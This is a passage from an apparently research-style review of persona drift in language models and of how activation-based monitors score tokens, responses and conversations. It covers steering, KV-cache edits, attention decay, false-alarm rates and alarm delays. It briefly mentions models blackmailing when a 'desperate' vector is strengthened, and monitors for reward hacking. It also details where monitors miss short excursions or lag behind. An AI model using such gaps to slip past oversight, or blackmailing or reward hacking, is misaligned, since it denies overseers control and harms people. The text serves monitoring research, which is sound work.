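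Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a model may keep a steady tone over a conversation by activating representations of similar emotions afresh at each step, perhaps using earlier text. They don't rule out a lasting state that their methods missed. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a reply to their study, argues that these representations affect the output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in living things.

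An emotion that lasts only a few sentences can change what a model does. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it less common. A harmful decision may therefore depend on the model's state at one moment, even if the model would give its usual answers to other questions soon afterwards.

### Why a moving projection is weak evidence

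Activations carry much more than character. In ordinary chats, as Lu and colleagues found, differences between roles account for only a minority of the variation in activations, and a persona vector needn't be at right angles to the rest, such as topic and syntax. A chef's answers mention food more often than a lawyer's, for instance, so a vector for "chef" may also respond to recipes. As a simplification, one can write the projection at token t as

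s(t) = character + content(t)

where the first term stays the same for as long as the character does, and the second changes with every token.

A vector can separate long responses well and still be nearly useless at a single token. Suppose the projection onto some vector averages 4 for the helper in the router example and 6 for the cynic, and varies with content by a standard deviation of 4. If a researcher labels every token above 5 as cynical and the rest as helpful, and the variation follows a bell curve, 40% of the labels will be wrong. If the tokens were independent, averaging over 100 of them would reduce the standard deviation to 0.4 and the error rate to under 1%. But neighbouring tokens share a topic, so averaging over 100 of them may reduce the variation only as much as averaging over 10 independent ones, which would leave an error rate of 21%.

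Looking for a large spike makes the problem worse. If the projections follow the same bell curve and the tokens are independent, a 500-token response has about an even chance of containing at least one projection more than three standard deviations above average, even when the model stays in its helper character throughout.

Another problem is that Herrmann and colleagues built their vectors from averages over the text that follows a model's reasoning, but used them to read single tokens within the reasoning. The vectors may not represent the same thing there.

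Single tokens can also be poor guides to what a model represents. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave 1,024 picture captions to Qwen 3 14B and had it imagine each scene. They measured whether captions of similar pictures produced similar activations. Activations averaged over 128 generated tokens matched the pictures better than those from any single token, so the information seems to be spread across the response. The study tested the meaning of captions, not character. But a character also affects the whole response, and there is no obvious reason why a single token should show it better than an average does.

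When Wang and colleagues put the stock phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a response, the match between the activations and the pictures jumped before the model had written anything about the scene. The phrase apparently moved the model into a different phase of the task. On a graph of persona projections, a jump like that could easily look like a change of character.

The words alone don't explain these phases, because they disappeared when a different model read the same text. Researchers could therefore usefully check persona projections by having a second model read the transcript, if they build a matching vector for that model. A jump in both models is probably due to the wording, while a jump only in the model that wrote the text is due to how that model processes it, which may reflect a change of character or a change of task.

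To remove some of the unwanted variation, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the directions that explained half of the variation, and removed them from their emotion vectors. This reduced the fluctuations from token to token, so at least some of them were unrelated to emotion. The same method would be riskier for character. A model behaves most like the Assistant in neutral conversations, so removing those directions might also remove part of the Assistant.

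### What a convincing study would need

Suppose the projection onto a vector for contempt jumps at "Or don't" in the router response. The sour words alone might have caused the jump. To check, a researcher could put the same words in a response that quotes an angry customer. If the projection rises just as much there, it is tracking the wording. The researcher could also add the same plain sentence, such as "The cable is the grey one on the left", to both responses and compare the projections on that sentence alone, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the anniversary party. Any difference couldn't come from the words in that sentence, though it could still come from the topic of the earlier text.

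The jump should also be larger than the jumps along control directions. To build these, the researcher could shuffle the contemptuous and respectful responses together, split them into two arbitrary groups, take the difference between the groups as a vector, and repeat this 1,000 times. These vectors are built the same way as the original but have no consistent connection with contempt. Completely random directions would be a weaker test, because activations may vary little along them. If the researcher found the jump by searching all 500 tokens, it should be compared with the largest jump along each control vector anywhere in the response. Otherwise, a jump so large that it occurs at only 1% of tokens would still turn up about five times in every response.

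Neither control shows whether the model would act differently. To find out, the researcher needs to run the sick-parent test on copies cut just before and just after the jump. Pairs cut from parts of the response without a jump would show how much the answers vary anyway. The researcher should choose the cuts from the projections alone, before reading the text or the answers, to avoid picking a moment that merely sounds like a change of character.

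If the advice turns cold only after the jump, the researcher could keep the words before the jump and regenerate the rest while holding the projection at its earlier level. If the new advice is kind, the change along this vector helped cause the coldness. If it is still cold, the projection changed along with the character but didn't cause the character to change.

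## What carries a character from one token to the next?

After producing a token, a model discards most of its activations and keeps only the keys and values, which are stored in the KV cache. To produce the next token, it runs the same weights on the latest token and uses the cached keys and values from earlier ones. If a response turns sour at "Or don't" and is still sour a hundred tokens later, the information that kept it sour came through that cache.

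### Queries, keys and values

Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a key, which indicates what kind of information the token offers, and a value, which contains the information. It also computes a query, which indicates what would be useful at the current token. Each is a list of numbers. The head compares the current query q with the key k of every earlier token, then adds up the values v, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match:

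weight of token j = e^(q · kⱼ) / (sum over earlier tokens i of e^(q · kᵢ))

output = sum over earlier tokens j of (weight of j) × vⱼ

Real heads also include the current token and rescale the scores q · k first.

Suppose a user has asked for a weary repairman's advice about a router, and one attention head helps set the tone. Its query is (1, 0). The key for "weary" is (2, 0), and the keys for "router" and "cable" are (0, 1) and (0, 2). The scores are 2, 0 and 0, so "weary" gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or 79%. If each word's value is a single number for sourness, 5 for "weary" and 0 for the other two, the head adds 3.9 to the sourness of the current token.

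After 20 more neutral tokens, "weary" gets only 25% of the weight, and the head's output falls to 1.3. But if the model has also written ten sour words of its own, each with the same key as "weary" and a value of 4, the output recovers to 3.2. Only 0.4 of that comes from the user's instruction, and the rest comes from the model's own words. A character can therefore persist after the instruction that produced it has lost most of its influence.

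Attention heads in each layer read only that layer's entries in the cache, so a result computed in a high layer can reach the lower layers at a later token only by affecting a word the model writes.

### A rhyme chosen a line ahead

The cache can also carry a plan for words that the model hasn't written yet. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2025 study in which Claude had to rhyme with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the first word of the new line. The model could read it from the cache at later tokens, and the feature made words leading up to "rabbit" more likely.

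Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested for such plans with simpler methods and in many more models. When they steered the activations at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

However, a model may store a plan without using it. *Where's the Plan?* examined three families of models and found that a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all of them, with a stronger signal in larger models. The researchers then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The activations at the line break had much effect on the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B. The other models kept drawing on the word they had to rhyme with.

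These results are compatible. Steering shows that adding a strong enough signal at the line break changes later tokens, while patching tests whether the model's own signal there affects them. Similarly, a stored trace of a character could have a large effect when a researcher strengthens it but hardly any in normal use.

### Editing the character in the cache

Beckmann and Butlin looked for a stored character in Qwen 3 32B, using the conversation in which the model gradually turns into Aura, the character who talks as if it were conscious. When they capped only the model's own tokens, those tokens stayed near the Assistant, but the projections on the user's messages hardly changed. They suggest that the axis represents the user in those messages, and that the model's own character is active only while the model writes.

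The projections might also just follow the wording of the messages. A researcher could check this by having two very different users send the same message. If the axis describes the user, the projections should differ. In either case, little of the model's character shows up on this axis during the user's turn, so something must bring it back when the model starts writing again.

To find out what carries a character from one token to the next, Beckmann and Butlin edited the cache. They loaded an Aura conversation into Qwen and, without changing the text, shifted the stored entries by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. They edited only the entries for tokens in the model's own turns, in layers 32 to 47 of 64. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". Over 12 other questions,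 with ten answers to each, the average Aura score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on the scale from 0 to 9.

These results come from one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. Ten out of ten is also compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The most important control would be an edit of the same size along an unrelated direction, because a crude disturbance might also return a model to the answer it was trained on most.

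### What the edit proves

A model can recompute its cache from the text, a step engineers call prefilling. Services routinely do this when a conversation moves to another server, because transferring the cache takes a lot of resources. Apart from small rounding errors, the same model gets the same keys and values each time. So in normal use, the text and the weights determine everything in the cache. If it contains Aura, that is because of what the user and the model have written.

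The edit left the entries below layer 32 unchanged, and these should have been enough for Qwen to work out again from the text that the speaker had called itself a ghost. If Qwen did this at every token, the edit should have had little effect. Qwen therefore seems to rely at least partly on conclusions about the speaker that it stored earlier.

A less interesting explanation is that the edit is an indirect form of ordinary steering. An attention head's output is a weighted average of stored values, so shifting the values at the model's own tokens also shifts the output. If half of a head's weight falls on those tokens, half of the shift reaches the new token. This could make Qwen sound like the Assistant even if it doesn't normally use the cache to keep track of its character.

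Patching would be a fairer test, as it was for rhymes. A researcher could put Aura's lines into a conversation where the Assistant is reading them aloud from a novel, then copy the resulting cache entries into the original conversation. The words would be the same in both, and Qwen would have produced every entry itself. If Qwen then answered as the Assistant, that would show that the stored states carry the character in normal use too.

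An edit like Beckmann and Butlin's should also last only as long as the cache. If the service rebuilt the cache from the original text, Aura should return, unless the model had already written enough as the Assistant to outweigh the earlier turns. A change of character that has never affected the text would be lost in any rebuild.

### Does the opening instruction fade?

In the repairman example, neutral text reduced the weight on "weary" from 79% to 25%. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed that something similar causes drift. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score the answer. Over 200 conversations, the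 models followed their instructions less and less within eight rounds. They also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which they could only have picked up from its messages.

The researchers measured attention separately, in the smaller Llama 2 7B, by adding up the weights that one head gave to the system prompt. The prompt's share of that head's attention stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a response, then dropped sharply between turns. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have declined smoothly, with a 50-token prompt getting half of the attention after 50 more tokens and a tenth after 450. If the share of attention matters for character, this pattern suggests that the system prompt loses influence mainly when someone else's text arrives, and much less in the middle of a response.

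Li and colleagues say they observed only that attention and obedience fell together. As a partial test, they raised the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. For the same loss of general knowledge, models followed their instructions better with this change than with two other methods, although repeating the system prompt worked better late in a conversation. More attention evidently strengthens an instruction, but it would also help if the drift had another cause, such as the influence of the other speaker's style.

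Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the cause more directly, in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments gave a model two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, and measured how far apart the activations remained. The difference shrank roughly as

difference ∝ t^(−α)

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In most layers of trained models, α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At 0.65, a 64-fold increase in t leaves only 7% of the difference.

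Xiang then cancelled the dilution by raising the prompt's attention scores as the text grew. In the last layer of one small model, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, so 35% of the difference would remain after a 64-fold increase in text length. As a control, an equally strong boost to the start of the later text lowered α only to 0.53. Calibrating the boost for each head stopped the difference from shrinking, but it more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. These results are good evidence that dilution causes the prompt's effect on the activations to fade in these models.

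It is weaker evidence about drift in character. In a test closer to a real chat, a small Qwen model had to keep answering in French over eight turns. Its share of French fell from 90% to between 81% and 87% after the first turn, and most of the boosts seemed to reduce the decline. A constant boost did about as well as one that grew with the text. Each condition had 32 conversations, so Xiang treats the differences as trends.

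Attention weights are a poor measure of how much the prompt influences later tokens. Trained models give a lot of weight to the first token and to punctuation, which carry little information about the prompt. Later tokens also absorb information from the prompt and pass it on, so a model can be using an instruction without attending to it directly. Both are problems for *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026), which uses the average last-layer attention to the prompt as a token-by-token sign that the instructions are losing their influence on the model.

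Most of what survives is in the text. Xiang let models write freely from different prompts and trained a classifier to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre in the prompt, but it identified the prompt's language 81% to 84% of the time. Each French sentence makes the next one likely to be French, even when the prompt has little direct influence left. Still, between 4 and 11 of every 32 responses from one model changed language along the way. A character that affects every sentence might persist, and occasionally be lost, in the same way, but one that seldom affects the wording would have less to sustain it.

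Researchers still treat attention decay as one possible cause of persona drift among several. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) calls it a hypothesised contributing mechanism. The paper also cites an argument that attention cannot increase a model's focus when distracting text builds up, and suggests that training models to give socially desirable answers may worsen drift.

Attention decay also can't explain every kind of drift. It could explain why assigned roles fade, because those roles come from an instruction in the prompt. But Lu and colleagues' models drifted without a system prompt, so there was no opening instruction for them to attend to less. And many of Ding and colleagues' models drifted more after real coding sessions than after filler of the same length, although length alone would have affected both equally.

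### Who lasts through a conversation?

Philosophers disagree about whether these links between passes are enough to make a single lasting speaker. Birch thinks they aren't. On a common view of personal identity, people remain the same over time because their memories, beliefs, desires and character carry over from one moment to the next. As Beckmann and Butlin present his argument, successive steps in a chat share only the transcript and similar weights, which is far too little for the same speaker to persist in this way.

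Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation does last. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum reply to Birch, repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may take turns running the cart, but it is still a real cart that customers can rely on.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) summarises how Chalmers reaches this view by elimination. He rejects the model's weights because they are only numbers, which do nothing until a machine runs them. He rejects any single machine because services move conversations between machines. A virtual instance, meaning one model running one conversation on whatever hardware is available, survives those moves. But a service can also switch models partway through a conversation, and the user still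 seems to be talking to the same party. Chalmers therefore chooses the *thread*, a series of instances that each take over the conversation so far from the one before.

Congdon objects that threads, if they exist at all, exist only on a very small scale. Some models send each token through a different subset of their weights. Congdon also expects that alternating between two companies' models, token by token, would produce coherent text, though he hasn't tried it. If he is right, coherent text is not evidence of a single continuing author. Beckmann and Butlin answer the first case by pointing out that every token still goes through the same attention layers, so the cache works as usual. Two alternating models are a harder case, because each would have to build its own cache from the shared text.

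Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance. They argue against Birch that the cache carries far more than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of what these links carry resembles beliefs and intentions, such as the plan to end on "rabbit".

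The size of the cache is a weak argument by itself, since the text and the weights determine everything in it. The rhyme example is better, but in most of the models tested in *Where's the Plan?*, the plan at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, so it wasn't functioning as an intention. Moving a conversation between servers is another difficulty, because only the transcript is transferred. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the same model will reconstruct the same states from the transcript, including the plan to use "rabbit". They accept that one could call this either a single interrupted instance or a series of instances that each relive the past of the one before.

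They point out, against Chalmers, that a new model can't use the old model's cache. Suppose a service switches models just after "His hunger". The new model reads those words, makes its own plan, and might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". The switch replaces most of what the old model had represented with different states all at once. They conclude that such a conversation has two minds in succession. Keeling and Street would still count them as one character if the new model behaved as the old one would have. A tester could check this by giving both models the same transcript and asking each about the sick parent.

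Both the thread and the virtual instance can remain the same while the Assistant turns into Aura. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two views that treat the character as part of what makes a mind. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of an instance in which one character is active. A switch of character would then be a switch to a different mind, and one conversation could contain several minds in turn. One argument for this view is that the Assistant and Aura each have fairly coherent values, while an instance that includes both does not, so treating them separately should give better predictions.

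The main objection to treating Aura and the Assistant as separate characters is based on the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and most people would still call him the same man. Aura likewise has access to everything the model stored while it was the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin accept this as a real drawback of treating the two as separate, because Aura would begin already connected to somebody else's mental life.

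Beckmann and Butlin's capping experiment raises another problem. If a mind exists only while its character is active, it would vanish whenever the user wrote a message. They prefer to say that the mind continues through the user's turn, because the cache leaves the model ready to resume the same character. Their claim depends on the cache edit, which was tested on only one conversation, so it is no more secure than that experiment.

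On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a given character, wherever that character appears. Suppose a user grows attached to a character called Aura, loses the account, and later brings Aura out again in a new conversation with the same model. It seems natural to say that the user has partly got Aura back. But the new Aura remembers nothing of the old one, and two Auras talking to different people could hold contradictory beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin compare such Auras to branches of one mind that have had different experiences.

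This view depends heavily on whether characters occupy distinct regions of activation space. If the regions blend into each other, there is no fact about whether the second Aura is the same character as the first or only a similar one. If post-training ever left the Assistant as the only character, the view would imply that each model has one mind, present in all of its conversations at once.

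## How finely should a monitor look?

An operator monitoring a model in use must decide how much text to score at once: a whole conversation, a single response, a segment of ten or twenty tokens, or one token. Drift in a therapy-like conversation takes several turns, while the router response turned sour within a few words, so the best unit for one may work poorly for the other.

### What averaging hides and what it brings out

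Suppose the projection onto a contempt vector rises by 4 units for 20 tokens in the middle of a 400-token response, then returns to normal. This raises the response's average by 20 × 4 / 400, or 0.2. If the averages of ordinary responses already vary by a standard deviation of 0.5, perhaps because some topics are more heated than others, this response won't stand out. If it is one of 15 responses of this length in a conversation, the conversation's average rises by only 0.013.

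But averaging also reduces noise. Suppose content makes the projection vary from token to token with a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier example, and that the tokens are independent. Averaging over n tokens then divides the standard deviation by √n. The table compares the 20-token excursion with a shift of 0.5 units that lasts the whole conversation. Each figure is the change in the score divided by the score's standard deviation.

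| Text averaged | 4 units for 20 tokens | 0.5 units throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 20 tokens | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| One response (400 tokens) | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Conversation (6,000 tokens) | 0.3 | 9.7 |

A change is easiest to detect by averaging over about as many tokens as it lasts. The table overstates how well long averages work, because neighbouring tokens share a topic. If topic alone gives response averages a standard deviation of 0.5, the lasting shift is about one standard deviation in a single response, and averaging over more responses on the same topic hardly helps.

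The units also differ in how late they give a warning. A response average is complete only when the response is, and by then the user may have read it. A running average can raise an alarm earlier. The usual kind, an exponential moving average, stores a single number and updates it at each token:

new average = 0.1 × new score + 0.9 × old average

If every score rises by 4 from some token onwards, this average covers 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the rise after n tokens, which is 52% after 7 tokens and 88% (3.5 units) after 20. An alarm set 2 units above normal would go off at the seventh token, but one set at 3.6 would miss a rise that lasted only 20 tokens. Giving each new token a weight of 0.5 would cover 94% of the rise in four tokens. But if the tokens are independent, noise alone would then give the average a standard deviation of 2.3, compared with 0.9 for a weight of 0.1.

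Projections take about the same amount of computation whichever unit the monitor uses, because even a conversation average needs a projection at every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters, reading the same text, would take about 8 billion. Frequent checks require much more computation when they involve having a second model read the text or generating answers to test questions.

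### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor checks every token and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 400-token response is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%.

Real errors cluster, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and each token's activations draw on the tokens before it. A running average adds to the clustering, because successive values reuse most of the same scores. The expected number of false alarms in the response is still 0.4, but if they come in runs of ten, there are only 0.04 runs per response on average, so about 4% of responses contain one. Errors also concentrate in certain conversations. A novelist writing a villain could set off a contempt monitor repeatedly, while thousands of other users never do.

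An operator should therefore measure false alarms on whole sessions instead of estimating them from a per-token rate. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did this for a probe that detects help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds at which no more than 5% of harmless validation sessions raised any alarm. On new harmless sessions, the probe flagged 0.8% of segments and 5.4% of sessions. Their figures imply that harmless sessions averaged about 13 segments, so the probe would have flagged roughly 10% of sessions if its errors were independent. Differences in session length may explain part of the gap between 10% and 5.4%.

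False alarms were much more common in sessions that contained some harmful material, where the probe flagged 21% of the segments labelled harmless. When the researchers inspected the flagged segments, many did seem to contain harmful content, so some of the labels were probably wrong.

### Reading the model before it writes

A monitor can first take a reading relevant to the response at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the persona-vector method, used readings from this point in 2025 to predict how strongly the response would show a trait. This takes one projection per trait and gives a warning before the user sees any of the response. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes their method as the state of the art for monitoring character from inside a model.

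Such a reading can show what the prompt has made likely, for instance when a system prompt calls for cruelty, but not which response will be sampled. In the router example, where 5% of responses end with a cold character, the reading would be the same for the cold responses and the kind ones, so at best the operator could learn from it that the risk is 5%.

Where exactly the monitor takes a reading matters too. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion readings at the colon just before a response matched the emotions in the response much better than readings at the end of the user's message. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) accordingly takes its readings after adding the markers that open the assistant's turn. But it averages them over many questions to track how fine-tuning changes a model, rather than to monitor one conversation.

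*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several ways of detecting drift inside a model during fine-tuning, including persona vectors and trait-space monitoring. It finds that none reports a null test, a basic control that measures how often a method reports drift when nothing has changed. Without one, an operator couldn't set a sensible threshold for flagging drift.

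### Monitoring a whole conversation

Over longer stretches of text, activations can distinguish characters well. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, a 2026 workshop paper, examined 2,940 conversations between Gemma 2 27B and simulated users with contrasting personalities, such as ironic and diplomatic. The model took on the user's manner without being told to. Its average activations for contrasting groups were between 3.4 and 6.4 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between them would misclassify 4.5% of cases at the lower figure and fewer than 0.1% at the higher one. The model's writing also differed between groups, according to both a judge model and simple measures of the text.

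The main difficulty is that the model's position varies with topic. When the users had no assigned personality, topic category explained 53% to 64% of the variance in that position. Creative writing and politics were at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic, so a monitor with one threshold for all topics could report a change of character whenever a user switched between them. Comparing each conversation with others on the same topic would help. If topic explains 60% of the variance, subtracting each topic's average reduces the standard deviation to √0.4, or about 63%, of its original value.

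A model that mirrors an ironic user may also be changing only its manner. Lu and colleagues propose using the Assistant Axis to measure in real time whether a deployed model is keeping its intended identity, as a complement to tests of behaviour. Ding and colleagues ran such a test by asking questions in copies of coding sessions, which requires no access to activations.

*Nautilus Compass* describes a system that also works without access to activations. It compares each prompt with short texts called anchors. Users can write their own anchors, for example to describe a mistake that the model keeps repeating. When the system detects drift, it reports which anchor matched, which makes an alarm easier to check than a single number. However, it can find only the kinds of drift that somebody has described.

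### How production monitors combine tokens

The monitors with the best evidence behind them mostly detect harmful content, not changes of character, but their designers had to solve the same problem of turning thousands of token scores into one decision.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes only on users' prompts, not on the model's responses. Averaging scores over the whole prompt works poorly when the prompt is long. Suppose 20 consecutive harmful tokens score +5 each and all the others score −1. With a threshold of zero, the probe would flag a 100-token prompt, where the average is +0.2, but miss a 10,000-token prompt, where it is −0.99. One of their designs instead averages over every window of 10 tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that seem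 relevant, and takes the highest result, which would be +5 in both prompts. However, a longer prompt also contains more harmless windows that could score highly.

Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompts. The researchers also used the probe alone for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

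Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, had to judge responses as the model wrote them. Their training labels covered whole exchanges, which creates a problem for any monitor that runs during a response. In the router example, if the complete response carried the label "cynical", ordinary training would push the probe to call "Hold the button on the back" cynical too. A kind response might open with the same words, so the probe would end up giving that opening a score of about 50%. Their solution averages the scores over 16 tokens, then weights each position's contribution to the training loss by

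weight at position t = e^(z(t)/τ) / (sum over all positions u of e^(z(u)/τ))

where z(t) is the averaged score at position t and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −2, −2, −2 and 3, the last position gets 98% of the weight. The harmless opening then has almost no effect on training, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange has a large one. Both the averaging and the weighting made the probe better at stopping jailbreaks, and together they did better still.

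In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average. If the score passes a threshold, a second model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. A final alarm blocks the rest of the response. The researchers ran this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second model. The full system flagged 0.05% and used 3.5% as much computation as its predecessor. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat it and found one serious weakness.

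A probe with a short window can still react too strongly to single words. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue that probes like these rely on a few high-scoring tokens, and so raise false alarms when experts use dangerous-sounding terms for ordinary purposes. During training, they average the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that one suspicious window isn't enough, and penalise uneven scores in harmless examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their method detected 36% more harmful exchanges than strong existing probes for live monitoring.

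The windows overlap, however, so requiring eight of them is a weaker condition than it seems. One token that scores 32 above its neighbours raises all 16 windows that contain it by 2, which is enough to fill all eight places. The penalty on uneven scores presumably does much to prevent this. He and colleagues also add delay by applying a moving average with a weight of 0.1 to scores that are already averages over 16 tokens. A 20-token excursion then reaches at most 75% of its full height, four tokens after it ends, compared with 88% under the moving average alone.

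### Labels for segments

Alfano and colleagues changed the labels instead. A judge model split each session into segments of one request, action or explanation, and labelled each segment separately. The researchers trained their probe on more than a million segments. The probe learns to update a small memory that it carries from token to token, so it doesn't need a fixed window.

To isolate the effect of the labels, they trained otherwise identical probes on segment labels and on a single label per session. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

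| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful responses | Finding harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per segment | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The probe trained on session labels was slightly better at recognising that a session contained harm, but little better than chance at locating the harm within it. Persona vectors, which researchers build from averages over whole responses, may be just as poor at finding the sentence where a response turns cold.

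With the thresholds described earlier, the final probe detected 93% of harmful segments, compared with 73% for a large language model reading the text. Although the probe monitors single tokens, its first alarm often came after the first harmful segment had ended. Of the 2,828 sessions that contained harm, the alarm came during that segment in 56%, before it in 10%, after it in 28% and never in 6%.

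The text-reading models were better than the probe at judging isolated requests when the operator could tolerate few false alarms. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, some more than a million tokens long, the probe flagged 0.56%, while none of the three text-reading models flagged more than 0.09%. But those models judged whole sessions, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

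### Acting on an alarm in time

A monitor's delay also depends on the software that runs the model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source system that delivers activations to probes while a model is in use. The operator can take readings at the last prompt token, at every generated token, or at every second or tenth one. A probe can run inline, which holds back the next token until the probe returns a result, or in the background, where it can't stop the response.

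Inline probes add time to every token. On a laptop, eight small ones added 1.28 milliseconds per token to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or 2.7% of the time the model took to write a token. Khatri hasn't measured the added time on graphics processors, where it could be a larger share. Background probes can fall behind. One that took 100 milliseconds per reading, about twice as long as the model took per token, missed about half the readings. Pausing the model for each reading prevented this but halved the model's speed. Without the pauses, the probe would still have taken about ten readings during a 20-token excursion, but it could have missed a change at a single token.

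Even an inline alarm can't stop a response immediately on a busy server, because the server schedules many users' requests together and can stop one only at the next step. Khatri therefore advises expecting at least one extra token. Alfano and colleagues avoided showing users unchecked text by holding back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and a dedicated processor for the probe, the model's output fell by 0.6%. When the probe shared the model's processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

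### From harmful content to character

The methods for combining scores, setting thresholds and escalating doubtful cases don't depend on what the scores measure, so they should work for monitoring character too. The labels are harder to transfer. A judge can follow a written policy to decide whether a segment helps someone break into a computer, but there is no comparable policy for deciding which sentence shows a different character, and researchers don't agree on what a character is.

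On broadly defined "high-stakes" conversations, He and colleagues' method improved on the probe it was based on by only 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, and other probes sometimes did slightly better. They attribute these results partly to loose definitions. These conversations were also much shorter, at about 300 tokens compared with 3,000, so the definitions may not fully explain the results.

It makes sense to block a response after one clear alarm about harmful content, because instructions for an attack are harmful even if the model is the Assistant before and after writing them. But an alarm about character is only a reason to test how the model would answer next, since a cold sentence may be just a joke or part of a role the user requested.

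This problem is worse if switches are rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a real switch, and a monitor catches 90% of switches while wrongly flagging 0.05% of other responses. In 10,000 responses, it would raise on average 0.9 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be right. Nobody knows the true rate of switches, so we can't tell how realistic this example is.

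Some recent monitors come closer to tracking character because they check for misconduct by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that begins with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally human review. Cheating is evidence about a model's dispositions, but a model that cheats on one coding test might still give its usual answers on every other subject.

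### When the measure changes

A monitor that uses the same direction throughout a conversation assumes that the direction keeps its meaning. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for factual truth could reverse on some topics as a conversation went on. Averaging over a longer span would not solve this, because it reduces noise but does not correct a reversed sign. The monitor might therefore report a change of character when only the relation between the activations and the trait had changed, or miss a real change.

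An operator could check for this by inserting a few sentences of known tone into copies of the conversation. In the first section's example, polite text averaged 1.4 on the rudeness vector and rude text 6.4. If polite and rude sentences averaged 3.8 and 4.0 after thirty turns, the vector would no longer measure rudeness in that conversation, and its threshold would be meaningless.

Some evidence suggests that long contexts make monitoring harder in general. In Alfano and colleagues' simulated sessions, every method they compared, including the models that read text, became less accurate when more text came before the segment. But the later segments also had different content, so length may not be the cause.

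A monitor can read a model's written reasoning one sentence at a time as a separate source of evidence, but that reasoning is becoming less complete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

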